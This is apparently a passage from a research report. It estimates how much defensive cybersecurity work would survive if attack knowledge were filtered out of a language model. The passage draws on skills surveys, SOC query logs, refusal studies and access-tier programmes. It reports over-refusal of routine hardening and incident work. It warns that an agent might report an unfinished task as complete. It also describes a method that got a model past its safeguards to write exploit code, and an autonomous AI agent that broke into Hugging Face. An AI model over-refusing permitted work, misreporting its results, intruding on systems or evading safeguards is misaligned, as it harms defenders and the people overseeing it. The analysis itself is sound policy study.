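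Employers also buy specialist skills from other companies, and these purchases don't appear in their job adverts. In the UK government survey, 32% of firms that sell security products or services had someone working in security testing, and 20% had someone in incident response. These are shares of firms, and the typical firm had only three or four people in security roles, so the figures are consistent with the 2%. They also show that specialist work is concentrated in firms that sell it. Such firms employ about 69,600 people in security roles, according to the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026). That is nearly half as many as the 143,000 people in the whole UK security workforce at the end of 2024.

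Job adverts measure hiring, which can change differently from the amount of work. UK adverts for core security roles fell by 33% in 2024, while the estimated workforce grew by 5%. Specialists who change jobs often will also produce more adverts than an equally large group who stay in their jobs.

The jobs data's biggest omission is people who look after security as part of another job. The UK survey's figures imply about 1.4 million businesses with at least one employee, or ten for every security professional. In most businesses without a security professional, someone such as the office manager or owner sets up the accounts and backups. Their security work is almost entirely like the five cases, and vacancies for security analysts don't include it. Job counts therefore probably understate the routine share of all defensive work, though they may describe paid professional work reasonably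 well.

### Tasks that organisations are not confident doing

For the UK study of missing skills, the research company Ipsos asked the person responsible for security at each of 1,061 businesses, even if that was the office manager, how confident they were about particular tasks. A business had a "basic" skills gap if that person lacked confidence in at least one of nine tasks that the business had not outsourced. In the 2025 edition, 49% of businesses had such a gap.

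A newer edition, with interviews from August to October 2025, came out in September 2026. *Nine basic security tasks* (Heaton, 2026), a consultancy's summary for small firms, reports that the figure had risen to 57%. The last column below gives the highest level of knowledge each task normally needs.

| Basic task | Not confident, 2025 edition | Not confident, 2026 edition | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
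| Detecting and removing malware | 23% | 38% | 2, unless a tool does it |
| Storing or transferring personal data securely | 25% | 31% | 0 |
| Restricting which software runs on devices | 19% | 28% | 0 |
| Setting up a configured firewall | 28% | 26% | 1 |
| Choosing secure settings | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| Setting up automatic updates | 13% | 11% | 0 |
| Setting up new accounts securely | 12% | 10% | 0 |
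| Controlling who has administrator rights | 12% | 9% | 1 |
| Creating backups | 7% | 7% | 0 |

Most of the rise came from malware, personal data and restrictions on software. Nobody tested the respondents, so the figures measure confidence rather than ability. For example, a manager may be confident about backups without ever having tried to restore one. Heaton notes that the researchers think the increase may reflect greater awareness, since well-publicised attacks on British retailers and a carmaker had made company boards ask harder questions.

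In the 2025 edition, 30% of businesses also had an "advanced" gap. The eight tasks counted as advanced were analysing a breach forensically (21% not confident), interpreting malicious code (20%), carrying out a penetration test (19%), designing secure networks and systems (18%), using threat intelligence tools (17%), deploying automated defences (14%), scanning for vulnerabilities (14%) and using tools to monitor users' activity (11%).

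Some tasks labeled advanced take little knowledge of attacks, such as running a vulnerability scanner or switching on a tool that records what users do. Malware removal is labeled basic, but a person needs level 2 knowledge to find malware that the antivirus program misses.

Sorting the gaps by level instead of by label gives a rough share. In the 2025 edition, the average business was not confident about 2.88 of the seventeen tasks, a figure found by adding up the percentages for each task. Levels 0 and 1 account for 1.56 of these, or 54%, if malware removal and every advanced task except scanning and user monitoring count as level 2. The share rises to 67% if antivirus software and the makers of automated defences supply the necessary knowledge.

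These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers wrote the list. Splitting "creating backups" into making, storing and restoring them would add two routine tasks. The survey also treated the two groups differently, counting a lack of confidence in an advanced task as a gap only if the business rated that task at least 5 out of 10 for importance. Only 13% of businesses considered the advanced skills essential. Without the importance rule, the advanced gap would have been larger, but much of the increase would have been for work those businesses didn't want done.

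The list of seventeen also leaves out writing and planning tasks, where businesses were even less confident. In the 2025 edition, 48% were not confident about developing a security strategy, 44% about preparing staff training, 43% about assessing risks and 41% about writing security policies. Each question went to only about 370 businesses, but all four shares are higher than the share for any technical task. Policies and training are close to the cases examined earlier, and a model behind either filter could do most of that work. Risk assessment is harder because it includes judging how likely an attack is.

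Only part of the demand for help with incident response is of this kind. In 2025, 32% of businesses were not confident about dealing with a breach and did not outsource the job, and Heaton puts the 2026 figure at 47%. Some of the knowledge they lack is level 0, such as whom to phone and when to tell the regulator. But finding out what the intruder did, and whether the intruder is still there, is specialist work. A small firm might well ask a language model both kinds of question on the same afternoon.

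Unmet need also varies with size. Among large businesses in the 2025 edition, only 13% had a basic gap while 25% had an advanced one, the reverse of the pattern for businesses as a whole. Public sector organisations were similar, at 14% and 21%. The researchers asked only about fifty organisations in each group, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the reversal is plausible. A hospital group has people who can configure a firewall, and is more likely to need outside help with reading malicious code. Among charities, 59% had a basic gap and 29% an advanced one.

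A task can involve a lot of work and still show a small skills gap because nearly everyone can do it. Only 7% of businesses were not confident about backups, but almost every business should be making them. A language model that speeds up a familiar task is also useful, and a survey of skills gaps does not measure that benefit.

### Questions to language models

Logs of real questions are better evidence of what people want from a model. Singh and colleagues studied 3,090 queries that 45 SOC analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors customers' systems around the clock.

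The largest group of queries, 31%, was about commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. Typically, an analyst pasted in a command from an alert and asked what it did. In another 22%, analysts asked GPT-4 to write or improve text, such as a description of an incident or an email to a customer. Program code, scripts and search patterns made up 11%. The rest covered many smaller subjects, including particular software products, threat intelligence, malware, network traffic and sign-in systems.

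Editing text is level 0. A model can correct the grammar of an incident report without understanding the incident, although it might change the meaning of terms it doesn't know. The level of a question about a command depends on what the analyst wants to know.

Suppose an alert contains a command that makes a Windows computer run a certain program every time it starts. A model can explain each part of the command from Microsoft's documentation, which is level 0. Administrators often use such commands, but so do intruders, to keep their access after the computer restarts. Recognising that an intruder may have run the command, and knowing which details make that more likely, is level 2. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers often went beyond a command's literal meaning to infer its purpose and point out suspicious behaviour. In one case it explained that a command was an attempt to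 sign in as a user without a password.

If a broadly filtered model explained only the syntax, an experienced analyst would lose little, because they could supply the second half of the answer themselves. A beginner might be reassured by a correct explanation of the syntax. Of the 45 analysts in the study, 24 were in the first tier, which does the initial sorting of alerts, but nearly all the participants had three to five years' experience, so beginners were rare.

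The share for this group is 22% if only the text queries count as level 0 or 1, and 64% if all the queries about commands and code count too. Including some of the smaller subjects would raise the lower figure, since questions about what a piece of software does, for example, are usually level 0. The upper figure is probably too high because some of the scripts were malicious and the analysts wanted to know what they were for.

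The sample has several biases. Participation was voluntary, one enthusiast sent about 17% of the queries, and 34 of the 45 analysts used the model only lightly. The two most common subjects stayed the same when the researchers left out the ten heaviest users, so the enthusiast does not explain the result. Company rules probably matter more, because analysts could not paste in confidential data, which would have excluded many detailed questions about a particular customer's break-in. GPT-4 also had no access to eSentire's internal systems. Both restrictions favour short, general questions that a manual can answer.

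Those conditions are also out of date. In 2023, an analyst copied one command into a browser window and read the reply. Current models can work as agents that collect evidence from several systems and investigate over many steps. An analyst who delegates the whole investigation needs the model to make the level 2 judgments that analysts made themselves in 2023.

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this difference. The study analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security operations, written between December 2022 and September 2025. The most common use was help with investigating and responding to incidents, ahead of productivity tasks such as scripting and report writing. Posters associated products built for security with more automated incident handling, and general-purpose models with scripting and writing,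 where a person keeps control and can easily check the result. They rarely described giving a model full control from start to finish.

This looks like a larger share of level 2 work than at eSentire, but the eSentire study counts requests to a model, while Nath and colleagues count online posts. An analyst may ask a model to improve an email ten times a day and never post about it, while people may argue at length online about a new product marketed for investigating alerts that they have never used. Nath and colleagues also found their posts by searching for terms such as "SOC AI", so they were unlikely to find posts by a compliance officer who uses a model to compare two standards.

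Both samples come from the part of defence where level 2 work is most common. Even there, at least a fifth of eSentire's queries needed no knowledge of attacks. The share is presumably much higher among people who run systems or write policies, whom these studies did not sample.

### Incidents that basic measures prevent

A developer might care more about how many attacks a filtered model's work would stop than about how much work the model could do. The UK's government-backed Cyber Essentials certification scheme is based on the idea that a few basic measures prevent many common attacks. It covers firewalls, secure settings, updates, user accounts, administrator rights and malware protection, which make up most of the survey's list of basic tasks.

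Verizon found that 31% of breaches with a known entry point began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability, so perfect patching could have stopped at most that share. In practice it would have stopped fewer, because attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a fix exists, as they did with Outlook. Similar limits for other measures cannot be added together, because two measures may block the same attack, and an attacker who finds one route closed may try another.

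An insurer could compare claims from certified and uncertified firms, but the comparison would probably overstate the benefit of certification, because firms that apply for a certificate are likely to be more careful anyway. Suppose 4 in 1,000 certified firms make a claim in a year, compared with 12 in 1,000 others, which is two-thirds fewer. If the certified firms would have made 8 claims per 1,000 without the certificate, the measures it requires halved their claims, and the rest of the difference came from the kind of firm that applies. A fair test would have to compare firms that were equally careful beforehand, or follow firms that a customer had forced to get certified.

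Counting prevented incidents also misses the benefit of least privilege, which often limits the damage from break-ins that still happen. It also measures the value of work, which can differ greatly from the amount. An administrator can make multi-factor sign-in compulsory in an afternoon and block thousands of attempts with stolen passwords. A forensic analyst can spend three weeks on one breach that has already happened, and the company may need that analysis to reopen safely. A share based on prevented incidents would therefore favour routine work more than a share based on hours, and the estimate below does not use prevented incidents.

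### An estimate and its assumptions

The other three measures can guide an estimate of the share of defensive work that would survive a broad filter:

share = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₅f₅

Each weight w is one type of work's share of all the time people spend on defence, and each f is the fraction of that work's steps that need only level 0 or level 1. The weights add up to 100%.

| Type of work | Weight, low case | Weight, high case | Fraction, low case | Fraction, high case |
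|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running systems: settings, access, updates, backups | 25% | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Governance: compliance, policy, risk, training | 25% | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Designing secure systems and software | 20% | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Monitoring and incident response | 20% | 15% | 22% | 64% |
| Attack specialists: penetration testing, malware analysis, exploit validation | 10% | 5% | 10% | 25% |

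All the weights are assumptions. The low case covers security professionals. It assumes three large groups of similar size, as in CyberSeek's data, and makes a generous allowance for attack specialists. The high case also includes people who look after security as part of another job, which makes running systems by far the largest type.

Most of the fractions are assumptions too. Those for running systems and governance reflect the earlier cases, in which the ordinary steps were level 0 or 1 and the exceptions, substitute measures and threat ratings were level 2. The fraction for design depends mainly on whether the filter keeps material on secure programming. The last fraction is above zero because even a penetration tester spends some time agreeing contracts and writing reports. Only the fractions for monitoring, the 22% and 64% from eSentire's queries, come from data, and that data is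 from a single company.

In the low case, the five products are 20, 17.5, 8, 4.4 and 1 percentage points, which add up to 51%. In the high case, they are 42.8, 22.5, 7, 9.6 and 1.3, which add up to 83%. On these assumptions, between about half and five-sixths of defensive work needs no more than level 1. The range is wide, and other equally reasonable assumptions could extend it by several points at either end.

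Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Assumption changed | Effect on the low case when it takes its high value | Effect on the high case when it takes its low value |
|---|---|---|
| Whose work counts (all five weights) | +10 points | −8 points |
| Fraction for monitoring | +8 | −6 |
| Fraction for design | +6 | −3 |
| Fraction for governance | +5 | −5 |
| Fraction for running systems | +4 | −7 |
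| Fraction for attack specialists | +2 | −1 |

Counting the office manager changes the estimate most, in both directions. In the low case, the next largest difference comes from whether explaining a command is level 0 or level 2. A company that monitors customers' systems could settle this by taking a few hundred queries and having analysts mark which answers depended on recognising an attack. That could replace the range of 22% to 64% with a much narrower one. The fraction for attack specialists hardly affects the total because they are such a small part of the workforce.

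The weights will also change. The trade publication SecurityBrief UK covers a study that forecasts a sharp increase in demand for compliance and assurance staff under a proposed British law, partly because the law would require organisations to report incidents within 24 hours. Moving 5 percentage points of weight from monitoring to governance would add 2.4 points to the low case. Employers in the UK survey expected AI to automate much of the junior monitoring work, which would shift weight in the same direction among human staff. But if a model takes over that work, a developer deciding what the model should know would still have to count it as demand.

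### Steps and whole tasks

The estimate counts steps rather than tasks, and this choice affects the result more than any assumption in the table. A task can still be done after filtering only if none of its steps needs the missing knowledge. If 95% of the steps in running systems are routine and each task has five steps, the share of tasks with no difficult step could be as low as 0.95⁵, or 77%. For monitoring in the low case, the share would be 0.22⁵, or about one task in two thousand.

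Applying the same calculation to all five types of work reduces the low case from 51% to 13% and the high case from 83% to 53%. This is too pessimistic, because it assumes that difficult steps are spread randomly across tasks, when they tend to cluster. A server whose backup fails after hardening may need several difficult steps, while the next nineteen servers need none. If the difficult steps were always concentrated in the same few tasks, the share of tasks would equal the share of steps. The true figure for whole tasks therefore lies between 13% and 51% in the low case, and between 53% and 83% in the high case.

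The more useful figure depends on how an organisation uses the model. If a competent person is in charge and hands over the routine steps, the share of steps is a fair guide to the work saved. If the model works alone, for example as an agent that hardens servers overnight, the share of whole tasks is the better guide, unless the agent can recognise a step it can't do and stop. A small firm's work is mostly routine, but it is the most likely to have nobody who can take over when the agent stops, because the office manager may also lack the necessary knowledge of attacks.

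All these figures are for a broad filter. With a narrow filter, the loss is limited to steps that involve carrying out an attack (level 3). In a pessimistic case, such steps make up half of the attack specialists' work, a tenth of monitoring and a twentieth of design. With the low-case weights, the loss is then 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 percentage points, which leaves 92%. A more optimistic case uses the high-case weights and assumes that these steps make up 30% of the specialists' work, 2% of monitoring and none of design, which leaves 98%.

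## Who bears the cost: specialists, ordinary staff and the people they protect

Ordinary staff are so numerous that small losses from filtering among them could add up to more than the large losses among attack specialists. The forum proposal rested on the idea that filtering would affect everyone but the specialists very little, which might seem to follow if specialists do only 5% to 10% of defensive work, as the estimate above assumed. Specialists also work mostly to protect other people, who would share the loss if that work became slower or worse.

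Nobody has measured these losses on a filtered frontier model. The closest evidence comes from today's refusals and classifier blocks, which can overstate or understate the losses from filtering. Some blocked requests are harmless and only look dangerous, and a filtered model would have answered them. On the other hand, users who are blocked know it and can often recover easily by rewording the request, asking another model or applying for an exemption, while users who get a poor answer from a filtered model may not notice.

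### Who has to apply for access

Anthropic and OpenAI both let vetted users use their models for security work that the models would otherwise decline. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for its newest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special access | Reviewing code, patching known issues, sorting security alerts | Nobody needs to | None | None |
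| Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, validating vulnerabilities | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, imitating real attackers | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 | None |

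Anthropic advises organisations to reserve the two higher tiers for small groups and to give Defense Access to the rest of the security team and to developers and others whose work involves security. Everyone else should need no special access. This fits the claim that few people need attack knowledge, since nobody should have to apply for access to harden a server, deploy a patch or write a policy.

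However, more people have to apply than the forum proposal suggested. In its categories for Fable 5, Anthropic listed incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign. A few months later, incident response and malware analysis appeared under Defense Access. The two lists cover different models, and unverified users may still get some help with this work. But a SOC analyst who wants to avoid interruptions now has to apply, and nearly half of US security job listings involve monitoring, incident response or similar work.

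OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Anyone can use its standard models for secure coding, threat modelling and general defence. Verified defenders can apply for Daybreak Blue, which covers malware analysis and incident response, while Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development. Individuals can't normally get Red, which matters more now because only Red reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An independent malware analyst with Blue approval therefore faces the same safeguards on those models as a member of the public.

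Attack specialists without the right access tier lose nearly all of the model's help with attack tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests to chain exploits, bypass sign-in checks or gain extra privileges. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the version for Red users, completed 95.0%. These requests closely match the level 3 work that a narrow filter targets, so such a filter could cause a similarly severe loss. The figures overstate a specialist's total loss, because specialists also do other work.

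### Refusals in a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals also affect more routine work. The study analysed 2,390 language-model requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

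The models declined 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude declined 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rate was highest for system hardening (43.8%), followed by malware analysis (34.3%), vulnerability assessment (22.7%) and incident response (18.9%). The models declined no requests about log analysis.

The paper does not give the number of requests in each category, so it is unclear how reliable the 43.8% refusal rate for hardening is. It could come from as few as 16 requests, 7 of them refused, in which case the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 67%. A reliable figure of 43.8% would be strong evidence against the claim, because hardening is among the most routine work in defence.

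The counting method raises further doubts. A program classed requests as hardening if they contained phrases such as "harden", "lock down" or "CIS benchmark", so it would have missed a plain question about turning off root logins. Another program searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals, including warnings such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". Good hardening advice often contains these phrases, for example to explain why an administrator should close a port, so some of the hardening "refusals" may have been helpful answers.

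Three of the researchers also checked 200 answers by hand. They found refusals in 35% of them, compared with the program's 50%, so they described their published rates as upper bounds. The overall rate may be about right, however. Their figures imply that about 35 of the 100 answers the program flagged were not refusals, and that about 5 of the 100 it passed were. Across the whole collection, the program passed far more answers than it flagged. If the same error rates applied there, the two kinds of mistake would nearly cancel, and the overall refusal rate would remain close to 12%.

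Wording explains only part of the problem. The models declined 30.5% of requests that contained one of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. These percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained such a word, so roughly seven in eight refusals had some other cause. The models declined 21.8% of requests from students who said their work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed those statements, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate such statements with attackers, who make them too.

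Some of the declined requests were not routine. One student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train other competitors. A narrow filter might reasonably remove the knowledge needed to write such a program.

Filtering would probably harm hardening less than these refusals suggest, because most of the knowledge is level 0 and a filtered model could still answer. The refusals understate the harm to log analysis, where recognising an intruder's actions takes level 2 knowledge. A broad filter could damage this work even though the models in the study never refused it. Refusals also do more harm when nobody is present to reword the request. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent could fail to secure a system and still report the task as complete.

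### Blocked fixes and wider safety margins

The models in that study are old, but similar complaints continued in 2026. Axios reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch's coverage, quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, who said Anthropic's Fable would decline even to read a blog post if it related to security. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said asking for secure code was enough to get a user moved to a weaker model.

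*Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026) describes a product engineer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for easy security improvements in his own product. Claude Code found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. He objected to applying for an exemption because he would have to show identity documents, accept data retention and wait for a decision that might go against him. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 then confirmed the problem, helped fix it and checked the result.

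A filter would affect some parts of this job more than others. Spotting the oversight and writing the fix are mainly secure programming, which a developer could keep in the training text. The engineer also wanted to know whether attackers could adapt published exploits against his service. That is level 3 work, and a model trained with either filter would probably do it badly.

Complaints like these don't show how often blocks happen, since people rarely post about requests that succeed. But Anthropic has acknowledged that one of its safeguards against attacks made ordinary work harder. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the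 method more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

A filter that removed ordinary technical pages along with those about attacks could have a similar effect, and it would be harder to correct than a classifier.

### Adding up the losses

Suppose 1,000 people each send a filtered model 100 security requests a month. Twenty of them are attack specialists, and the filter blocks 80% of their requests. It blocks 5% of the requests from the other 980. The specialists then lose 20 × 80 = 1,600 requests a month, and everyone else loses 980 × 5 = 4,900. Non-specialists account for about 75% of the blocked requests, although each specialist loses 16 times as many as each non-specialist.

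More generally, let s be the specialists' share of users, a the fraction of requests that specialists lose, and b the fraction that others lose. If everyone sends the same number of requests,

non-specialists' share of the loss = (1 − s)b ÷ (sa + (1 − s)b)

With s at 2% and a at 80%, non-specialists bear more than half the loss when b is above about 1.6%. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows.

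| Assumption | Specialists' loss | Others' loss | Others' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,600 | 4,900 | 75% |
| Specialists send three times as many requests | 4,800 | 4,900 | 51% |
| Each request a specialist loses is worth five times as much | 8,000 | 4,900 | 38% |
| Others lose 0.5% of requests instead of 5% | 1,600 | 490 | 23% |

The third row weights the losses by value, because a request to polish an email matters less than one to work out what an intruder did. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes five properties for judging a security request. Two of them, the request's defensive benefit and how often legitimate users make it, could be a starting point for such weights. The framework is meant for deciding what to refuse, but a developer could multiply these two properties to estimate how much defenders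 would lose from a filter.

The developer should then subtract whatever help the user can get elsewhere. If the model cannot explain a server setting but the user can find it in the manual, the user loses five minutes. If the model cannot tell a small firm whether a stopgap will block an attack, the firm may have to pay a consultant or take the risk. The requests ordinary users lose under a broad filter would mostly be exceptions like the small firm's question, so they could be worth more on average than ordinary users' requests in general. In the original example, the specialists' losses outweigh the ordinary users' only if a specialist's lost request is worth at least slightly more than three times as much as an ordinary user's.

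A realistic value for b depends mainly on the filter. The earlier estimate put 5% to 20% of the steps in running systems above level 1. If a broad filter made the model fail at most of those steps, a 5% loss would be a moderate assumption. None of those steps needed level 3, so a well-aimed narrow filter would bring b close to zero for such work. The direct loss therefore plausibly falls mainly on specialists if the filter is narrow, but this is doubtful if it is broad.

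Filtering could even help some ordinary users. A developer that trusted its filter might loosen its classifiers, because the model's answer to a request that slipped through would reveal less. Suppose, for illustration, that false alarms now block 3% of an administrator's requests and the filter would make the model fail on 2%. Removing the blocks and adding the filter would then leave the administrator better off. The gain would depend on whether the model could work out the missing knowledge for itself, since a developer worried about that would probably keep most of the classifiers.

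### People who never send a request

Counting lost requests also leaves out everyone who depends on a specialist's work. The freight company with its Outlook update and the furniture company with its permission scanner both relied on such work, and would suffer if the specialists worked more slowly or missed more.

Suppose an analyst writes a rule for detecting a new piece of malware, and 100,000 companies receive the rule automatically. With a weaker model, the analyst needs one more day. If the malware gets into one in every 50,000 unprotected companies each day, the delay leads to two more break-ins. The calculation of lost requests would include the analyst's time but not the harm to those two companies.

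An incident from July 2026 shows how a block can slow a response. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had obtained credentials and moved between several groups of machines over a weekend. The responders wanted to use language models to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events.

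Hugging Face's responders first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. The responders then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. It helped them build a timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys, and they finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, so many people outside the company had an interest in a quick and accurate analysis.

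The intruder turned out to be an OpenAI system. SANS, a security training organisation, explains that OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of two models with reduced refusals. SANS expects security chiefs to recognise the trouble with the response before anything else in the case. Fortune (2026) likewise found that Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model attracted more attention than the attack itself.

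In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), who writes for Cisco Talos, builds a broader argument on this case. He points out that an analyst whose request is refused has to do the work by hand, and that time is scarce during an attack. Attackers avoid the delay by choosing models with few restrictions. Frontier models used to be so much better that defenders could accept the inconvenience, but he thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, while the newest frontier models have stricter safeguards.

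The argument is convincing about who gets delayed, but less so about how much harm the delay does. Bianco says the switch to GLM-5.2 slowed the response, but Hugging Face's own account doesn't give the length of the delay. Hugging Face also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its main advice to defenders is to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident.

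Hugging Face's experience probably overstates the harm a narrow filter would do. A narrowly filtered model would keep level 2 knowledge, so it could recognise most of the intruder's techniques from the log, although it might fail on an unfamiliar exploit. The harm from a broad filter may be greater than this case suggests. The responders knew that the commercial models had failed, and they found another model. A broadly filtered model might instead have produced a tidy timeline that presented a decoy as the real attack or left out a stolen credential. If the company had relied on that timeline, it could have let the intruder back in.

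Security leaders have also worried that models would lose capabilities altogether. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of the Amazon researchers' method. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter of protest, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Experts told Axios that developers who feared punishment might remove abilities that defenders rely on. One such ability is writing a proof of concept, a small program that demonstrates a flaw. Security teams use it to understand and fix the flaw. Even a narrow filter would target this ability. A software maker that took longer to confirm flaws would leave its customers exposed for longer.

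### A separate model for verified users

A developer that filters attack knowledge out of its main model could keep an unfiltered version for specialists. This would be more expensive than today's verification programmes, which mostly change the safeguards around a model that already has the knowledge. The developer would have to train a second model or build the attack knowledge into a removable part. It would also need to guard the unfiltered version, since a thief who copied it would get the attack knowledge that filtering was meant to withhold.

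The conditions of today's programmes might exclude some people. Anthropic's programme is not available on its free plan. Individuals may have to show a physical identity document and take a live selfie. Most members must let Anthropic retain their data, which may be impossible for someone investigating a break-in under a strict confidentiality agreement. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a hardware security key.

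Small testing firms face a higher barrier. A firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates and evidence of recent work to get Red Team Access from Anthropic. Two experienced testers who started a company last month would not qualify this way. Anthropic also considers the legal environment an organisation operates in, and is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These rules are a reasonable way to keep attackers out, but they will also exclude some honest defenders.

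For ordinary staff, the greater difficulty is knowing in advance that they will need access. An office manager has no reason to apply until something goes wrong, and even a quick identity check of two days is a long wait during a ransomware attack. From December 15, 2026, organisations with Defense Access must also use a sign-in method that resists phishing, which a small firm that has just lost its passwords to phishing is unlikely to have.

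Such a firm could get help from a security company that has access. Anthropic allows approved companies to use its models in work for customers, as long as their staff operate the model and review the results. This requires separate approval, and the small firm still needs a provider it can call.

### Results without direct access

Ordinary staff often need a specialist's result more than a conversation with an expert model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which a powerful model runs in the background on one defined task and the user receives only the output, such as a suggested patch or a security alert. One of them, Claude Security, scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and proposes fixes for a person to approve.

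This arrangement could work well alongside a filtered assistant. An administrator would use the filtered assistant for settings and schedules, and a product built on an unfiltered model would find the flaws. This would make the existing division of labour between scanner makers and their customers more effective.

These tools are limited by price and scope. Claude Security was available only to customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan when it switched to Mythos 5. A product made for one task also can't help with a question its designers did not expect, such as which of two restrictions on a backup key is safer. Volunteers who maintain open-source software may have neither the money nor the time to use these tools, even though many companies depend on their programs. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects, but planned to start with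 a few larger grants.

### Documents and open-weight models

A cheaper remedy is to give an attack-free model a library of vulnerability reports and descriptions of attack techniques to consult during use. Supplying documents this way helped the filtered biology models, and a SOC could maintain such a library without much trouble. It would help experienced staff most, because they know what is missing and can judge whether the model has understood the documents.

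The office manager is in a worse position, because someone who doesn't recognise a command as an attack won't search for a document about it. Software could search automatically, but somebody has to choose the document library and keep it up to date. There may be no suitable document for a new kind of attack. The responders at Hugging Face had thousands of records of what the intruder did and still needed a model that could interpret them.

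Open-weight models helped both Hugging Face and the product engineer, and neither had to ask the developer for permission. Using one also let Hugging Face keep the stolen credentials in its log on its own systems. But as Bianco notes, hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business, and most organisations could not switch to one during a crisis. The engineer's solution was easier because he used models that European companies host. A firm that can't send evidence to an outside host would still need its own hardware and someone who can run the model.

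Some organisations may also be unable to use the model that worked. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) emphasises that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model only after trying others. A government agency or defence contractor may have rules against running Chinese software, even on its own machines.

This fallback also depends on other developers leaving attack knowledge in their models. If one company filters its models and open-weight developers do not, defenders and attackers can both download a replacement. If open-weight developers also filter, new attackers lose that option, and so do defenders who could not get verified access. Both groups could still use unfiltered models that people had already downloaded, but those would become less useful as software changed and better models appeared.
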